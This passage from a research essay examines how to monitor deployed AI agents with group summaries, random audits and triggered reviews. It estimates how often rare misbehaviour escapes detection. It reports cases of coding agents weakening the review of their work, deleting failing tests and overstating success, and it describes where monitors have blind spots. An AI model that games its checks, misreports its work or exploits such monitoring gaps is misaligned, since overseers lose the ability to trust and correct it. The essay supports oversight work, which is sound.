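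Checking whether a tail has the assumed shape takes far more data than making the forecast. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of a small model's answers with and without noise added to its input. With 2,000 prompts, the two tails seemed to differ clearly in shape, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about thirty times smaller. Even the smaller sample had 100 values in the tail, while Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten. They can use so few because they assume the shape and estimate only the line's position and slope, but ten values are rarely enough to show that the assumption is wrong.

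### Searching among unusual agents

Another remedy is to query unusual agents more often and give each of them less weight in the total. Suppose 1,000 of ten million agents would commit some act, and a researcher can query 26,000. The researcher flags the most unusual 1% of agents and spends half the calls on them:

| How the calls are used | Cases found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
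|---|---|---|
| All on a random sample | 2.6 | 620 |
| Half on flagged agents, who include 80% of the cases | 104 | 400 |
| Half on flagged agents, who include 1% of the cases | 2.6 | 870 |

If the flags are good, the researcher finds forty times as many cases, which is very useful for studying how they arise. The estimate of the total number of cases improves much less, because 200 cases are still hidden among the 9.9 million agents that receive only half the calls. If the flags are unrelated to the act, the estimate gets worse.

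Keeping outliers as groups of one, as APS does, has the same weakness, because it protects a rare agent only if the program recognises that agent as an outlier. APS set aside 5,200 outliers among ten million agents. If unusual profiles were unrelated to the act, those outliers would include, on average, about 0.5 of the 1,000 agents who matter.

There is good reason to doubt that unusual features mark unusual behaviour. In Granovetter's first crowd, raising the threshold of 50 to 51, instead of 1 to 2, stops the riot at 50 people. The person who stops it has an almost average threshold, so a search for outliers would miss them. The committed agents in the letter game run the same model as the other agents and differ only in their fixed strategy.

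Nearly identical inputs can also carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to get around the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Two agents whose prompts differ by a few words could differ as much in risk, and a program that groups agents with similar profiles would put them together.

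Flagging agents by their measured probability of the act, or of something close to it, is therefore better than flagging them by age, occupation or distance from the median profile. Measuring this probability takes calls for every agent ranked, so in a population of millions researchers can cover only a sample. Some of the calls should still go to agents chosen at random from the whole population. Researchers will probably find few cases this way, but without these calls they can't put a limit on how many cases they missed by relying on the flags.

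## What groups can and cannot tell a monitor of deployed AI agents

A monitor, the person or program that watches over deployed agents, uses LLM calls to read logs rather than to generate actions. In most of the experiments so far, language models simulated people, so not all of the results apply to monitoring deployed agents.

The results about sampling and audits apply to deployed agents because they hold for any list of items, whether simulated voters or the logs of coding agents. Correlated failures may matter even more for deployed agents, because thousands of them can share the same model, instructions, tools and permissions.

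The results about accumulating errors mostly don't carry over, because putting a log in the wrong group doesn't change what the agent did. It also no longer matters that language models vary less than people, since the monitor's job is to track the models themselves.

A simulation records exactly which option each agent chose, but a monitor of deployed agents has to judge what they did from logs, which adds a source of error. For example, it can misjudge whether a coding agent deleted a failing test to hide a problem.

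A program normally has to process every log before it can group the logs by what the agents did, so this kind of grouping saves analysts' time but few LLM calls. Grouping logs by model version, instructions or tools doesn't require reading them, but agents with the same set-up can still behave differently.

How much detail a monitor needs depends on the question:

| Question | Least detailed summary that is enough | What has to be true |
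|---|---|---|
| How common is a behaviour? | One share, from a random sample of records | The sample covers all agents, and the reader's error rates are known |
| Has it changed? | One share per group and period | The groups and the reader stay the same |
| Can it spread or synchronise? | Counts over time, plus who reads whose output and what the agents share | The records include these links, and past occasions resemble future ones |
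| Has any agent done something rare and severe? | One verdict for every agent | Every action is on record, and the reader recognises the act |
| Which agent did it? | The verdict and a link to the agent's own records | Identifiers tie each action to one agent |

### How common a behaviour is

The AI developer Anthropic built an early system for summarising use on a large scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it groups conversations with the company's Claude models:

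1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The program turns the topics into lists of numbers and sorts similar ones into groups with k-means clustering.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories to specific tasks.

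Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations and estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000. To measure its accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That is accurate enough for common topics but not for rare ones. The 5% figure implies about 20 categories. If the misplaced 6% were spread evenly over them, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all conversations. A topic with a true share of 0.1% would then appear to have about 0.4%.

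Anthropic later used similar methods to study agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message). Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of them and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

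These are shares of actions, not of agents. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls is 100 times as likely to appear in such a sample as one that makes ten. A monitor could estimate the share of agents by weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls its agent made. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from outside customers into one agent's session, so it can't calculate these weights.

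The result also depends on which agents the sample covers. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge about 8,600 real coding sessions from two sources. One was a public dataset, and the other was the internal work of Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. The table shows the share of sessions with severe cases:

| Behaviour | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
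|---|---|---|
| Weakening the review of its work without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating its success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Pooling the sessions would give a rate of about 1.1% for the first behaviour, which is not accurate for either source. A sample from the monitored part of a company's traffic may likewise not represent the rest. Even the developer may find it hard to work out how much of the traffic is monitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI. One of the exercise's main aims was to estimate what fraction of agent activity the company monitored, and it involved access to internal code and interviews with about a dozen staff.

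Errors by the reader matter most when the behaviour is rare. If p is the true share, s the share of real cases that the reader catches, and f the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose 0.05% of records show a behaviour, and the reader flags 90% of those records and 1% of the rest. It then flags 1.04% of all records, about 20 times the true share. A monitor who knows both flagging rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share. But if the 1% rate is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points, the calculated share is uncertain by about the same amount, which is twice the true share. People therefore have to check the flagged records before reporting a rate for rare behaviour.

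### Whether behaviour has changed

Comparing two periods requires fairly large samples. If a behaviour rises from 1% to 1.5% of records, samples of 10,000 from each period will show a difference of about three standard errors. With samples of 1,000, the standard error is as large as the difference.

Even a precise comparison can mislead if the mix of work has changed. Suppose agents show some behaviour in 1% of programming tasks and 5% of research tasks. If research grows from 10% to 30% of the work and the rest is programming, the overall share rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, although no agent has changed. Comparing each type of task separately avoids this error, so one share per group is much more useful here than a single total.

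A changing population affected Anthropic's measurements of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that both the new users and a change in projects after the holidays contributed to the fall, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

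The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so a monitor who tracked only the median would have missed the change. The mean would hardly have shown it either, because adding 20 minutes to the longest 0.1% of turns raises the mean by only 1.2 seconds. A summary has to include the part of the distribution where the monitor expects the change.

A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of a changing population. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. At that size, random error in the measured rates of common behaviours is tiny, but anyone comparing those rates over time still has to account for who joined. One remedy is to follow the same users or the same kinds of task.

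The language model that judges the records also has to stay the same. If a new model judges the second period, its stricter or looser standards will look like a change in the agents. The monitor can estimate how much of the difference the new model caused by having it judge a sample of the old records. If the monitor forms new groups because the old ones have split, it has to sort the old records into the new groups before comparing the periods.

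### Whether behaviour can spread or synchronise

Some problems are visible only in a group. Clio found a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor judging each one separately would have found nothing wrong. An investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

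Ordinary actions can also add up to harm. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as computing power. The system was overloaded whenever requests exceeded its capacity of one or two units. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds.

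Mori and Johnson then sorted the 154 agents from 43 runs into three types, using k-means on five measures of their behaviour:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent made a request | Rounds in which it did so during an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 74% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 21% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 18% |

The types are moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.458 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score compares each agent's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Mori and Johnson note that the score is optimistic because they calculated it from the same measures they used to form the groups.

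The mix of groups depended heavily on the prompt. About 73% of agents that the prompt described as optimistic were Opportunistic, while 58% of those it described as cautious were Conservative. The mix also changed in a series of runs with four agents and larger models, where 19 of 20 agents were Aggressive. Several conditions varied at once in those runs, so the number of agents per run may not have been the cause.

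That last figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. An overload requires requests from at least three agents, so the average agent made a request during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. The average for the Aggressive type is only 21%. Either way, the types describe how agents behaved under particular conditions, and a monitor shouldn't expect an agent to keep its type in another deployment.

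A monitor can predict overload from the total number of requests per round, without knowing the agents' types. When all three agents had the optimistic prompt and the capacity was one, the system was overloaded in 89% of rounds, compared with the 26% expected if each agent had made requests at random with probability 1/3.

In these runs, the system was overloaded because each of the three agents made a request about 90% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute overload to correlated reasoning, but the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. By their measure of diversity, the three agents were equivalent to 2.98 independent ones. A monitor therefore has to check the average level of demand as well as the correlation.

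Tracking spread requires more detail, because spread depends on which agents read which others' output. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a large live example. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), it grew from 149 agents on 30 January 2026 to over 27,000 on 5 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later reported over two million registered agents.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 of these agents over one month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. This suggests that behaviour can spread among deployed agents, but it is hard to tell influence from a shared cause in such records. Agents in one community may write alike because they read each other's posts, or because their owners gave them similar instructions. *Agents in the Wild* warns of an "illusion of sociality",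 in which agents produce the output of a social group without much of its substance.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes. If upvotes reflect how many agents read a post, the same sentence could reach thousands of agents or almost none, depending on which post it appears in. A summary that counts only how often the sentence appears would miss this, so it should also record how many agents read each post.

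A company's own logs may not include these contacts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. If one of them picks up a habit on Moltbook and uses it at work, the company's monitor may see the new habit but not its source. Several agents that change at the same time could then look like independent cases.

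### Whether any agent has done something rare and severe

Group averages are nearly useless for finding one serious act. In the study of tool calls, Claude rated the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the mean for each group of similar actions. If a group contains 999 actions rated 1 and one rated 10, its mean is 1.009. Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

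Rules that protect privacy can remove rare behaviour from a summary. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives an example minimum of 50 conversations. With that minimum, a group of forty misbehaving agents with one conversation each would disappear from the results even if Clio had sorted them perfectly. Anthropic doesn't apply these limits when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

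A worked case shows how much reading is necessary. A company runs 100,000 agents in 20 groups of 5,000, and 50 of the agents misbehave. The monitor doesn't know which ones. For now, assume that anyone who reads a misbehaving agent's full record recognises the problem:

| What the monitor reads | Agents read | Chance of finding at least one case | Cases found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random agent per group | 20 | 1% | 0.01 |
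| A random sample | 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| A larger random sample | 5,000 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Every agent | 100,000 | 100% | 50 |

The 1% hardly depends on how the 50 agents are spread across the groups. Even if all of them are in one group, they make up only 1% of it. Grouping helps only if it separates them from the rest. If they had their own group, a monitor would be certain to find a case by reading one agent from it.

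The sample of 5,000 is a good way to discover that a problem exists, but it measures the problem's size poorly. Its estimate of the number of misbehaving agents is right on average, but the standard error is 31 when the true number is 50. The sample also misses 47 or 48 of those agents on average. To have a 95% chance of finding all 50 by random sampling, the monitor would have to read about 99,900 agents.

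Reading only part of each agent's record makes a sample much less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the agents that misbehave each did so in one of 100 tasks, reading one random task from each of 5,000 agents would find a case only about 2.5% of the time.

Imperfect readers mainly create extra work. If a reader catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless agents, the chance of finding at least one case in the sample of 5,000 falls only from 92% to 90%. But the reader would flag about 50 harmless agents along with two or three real cases. If it read all 100,000 agents, it would flag 45 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones.

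OpenAI reviews nearly all of its internal coding trajectories. IT Brief Australia reports that among tens of millions of these, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. None triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million trajectories, about one in 20,000 triggered an alert, and a random sample of 5,000 would have had about a 78% chance of missing them all.

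The system also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the comparison would leave out any case that employees didn't notice and the system didn't flag.

For rare and severe acts, a description of each case is often more useful than a rate. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) accompanied six individual reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. Each report can explain what happened, although six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

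### Which agent did it

To identify an agent, a monitor has to keep the link from each summary to the original records. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, which Anthropic uses to watch for misuse of agents that operate a computer. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that cites the most relevant interactions.

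Grouping records by who produced them, instead of by similarity, can reveal harm that builds up over many actions. For example, clicking a button on a website is harmless in a software test, but thousands of clicks on advertisements may be fraud. Citations in the resulting report let a reviewer check it against the original records.

Staff compared a sample of the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The reports on individual users are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable but give no error rate. If a report seemed to show misuse, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

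The percentages cover ordinary and test interactions together. If omissions were unrelated to severity, a summary would leave out something important in about two of every 100 severe cases. The rate could be higher if severe cases tend to be long or unusual, so it would be worth measuring separately for those cases.

A summary can't show which agent took an action if the underlying records don't. Several agents may share one account, and one agent may start others to do part of its work. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because that is its own product. For agents that customers build, it often sees only separate requests, so it can tell that an action occurred and which customer's account it came from, but not which agent was responsible.

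Tracing agents' actions is already a large task. Mills (2026) reported in September, in the Axios article *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At that scale, investigators need groups to decide what to examine first, but they need the individual records to establish what each agent did.

### Combining summaries, audits and triggered reviews

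Three methods together can cover all five questions, though no single one does. Group summaries show changes and coordination, random audits measure how common a behaviour is, and event-triggered reviews look for severe acts. In a triggered review, a check that takes little compute runs on every record, and certain events, such as an irreversible action or the use of a permission the task didn't require, lead to a full reading. OpenAI also has models look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, which can reveal failures nobody anticipated.

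For the 100,000 agents, the monitor could proceed as follows:

1. Run the check on every agent's records. If it catches 80% of the misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 40 real cases and about 1,000 harmless agents.
2. Read the full records of all 1,040 flagged agents.
3. Read 200 random agents from the unflagged members of each group, or 4,000 in total.
4. Compare the groups' rates with those of earlier periods, and audit more agents in any group that has changed.
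5. After each confirmed case, search all records for agents that share its model version, instructions, tools or documents.

The first three steps require about 5,040 full readings, almost the same as the simple random sample of 5,000, but the monitor finds about 40 cases on average instead of 2.5. The advantage depends on what share of the misbehaving agents the check catches. If it caught only 2% of them, the monitor would find about three cases, hardly more than with random sampling alone.

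The audit puts an upper bound on how many agents the check missed. If it finds no case among 4,000 unflagged agents, the monitor can be 95% confident that the check missed at most about 74. Within a single group, 200 readings without a case only rule out a share of cases above about 1.5%. The audit will probably not find the ten agents that the check missed, since its chance of including even one of them is about 34%.

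The audit contains too few cases to measure how often the check succeeds, so the monitor also needs records in which the right answer is known. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current traffic. The tests measure success only on known kinds of misbehaviour, while the audits can reveal new kinds if those are common enough. OpenAI's system also has several stages, from probes of the model's internal activity through automated reviewers to people, so people see only what the earlier stages pass on.

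Grouping is more useful in the search that follows a confirmed case. If all 50 agents misbehaved because they read the same faulty document, one confirmed case could lead the monitor to the other 49, so the random sample of 5,000 would have a 92% chance of exposing the whole problem. If each agent misbehaved for a different reason, the search would find nothing more, and the monitor could find the rest only by reliably checking every agent's records.
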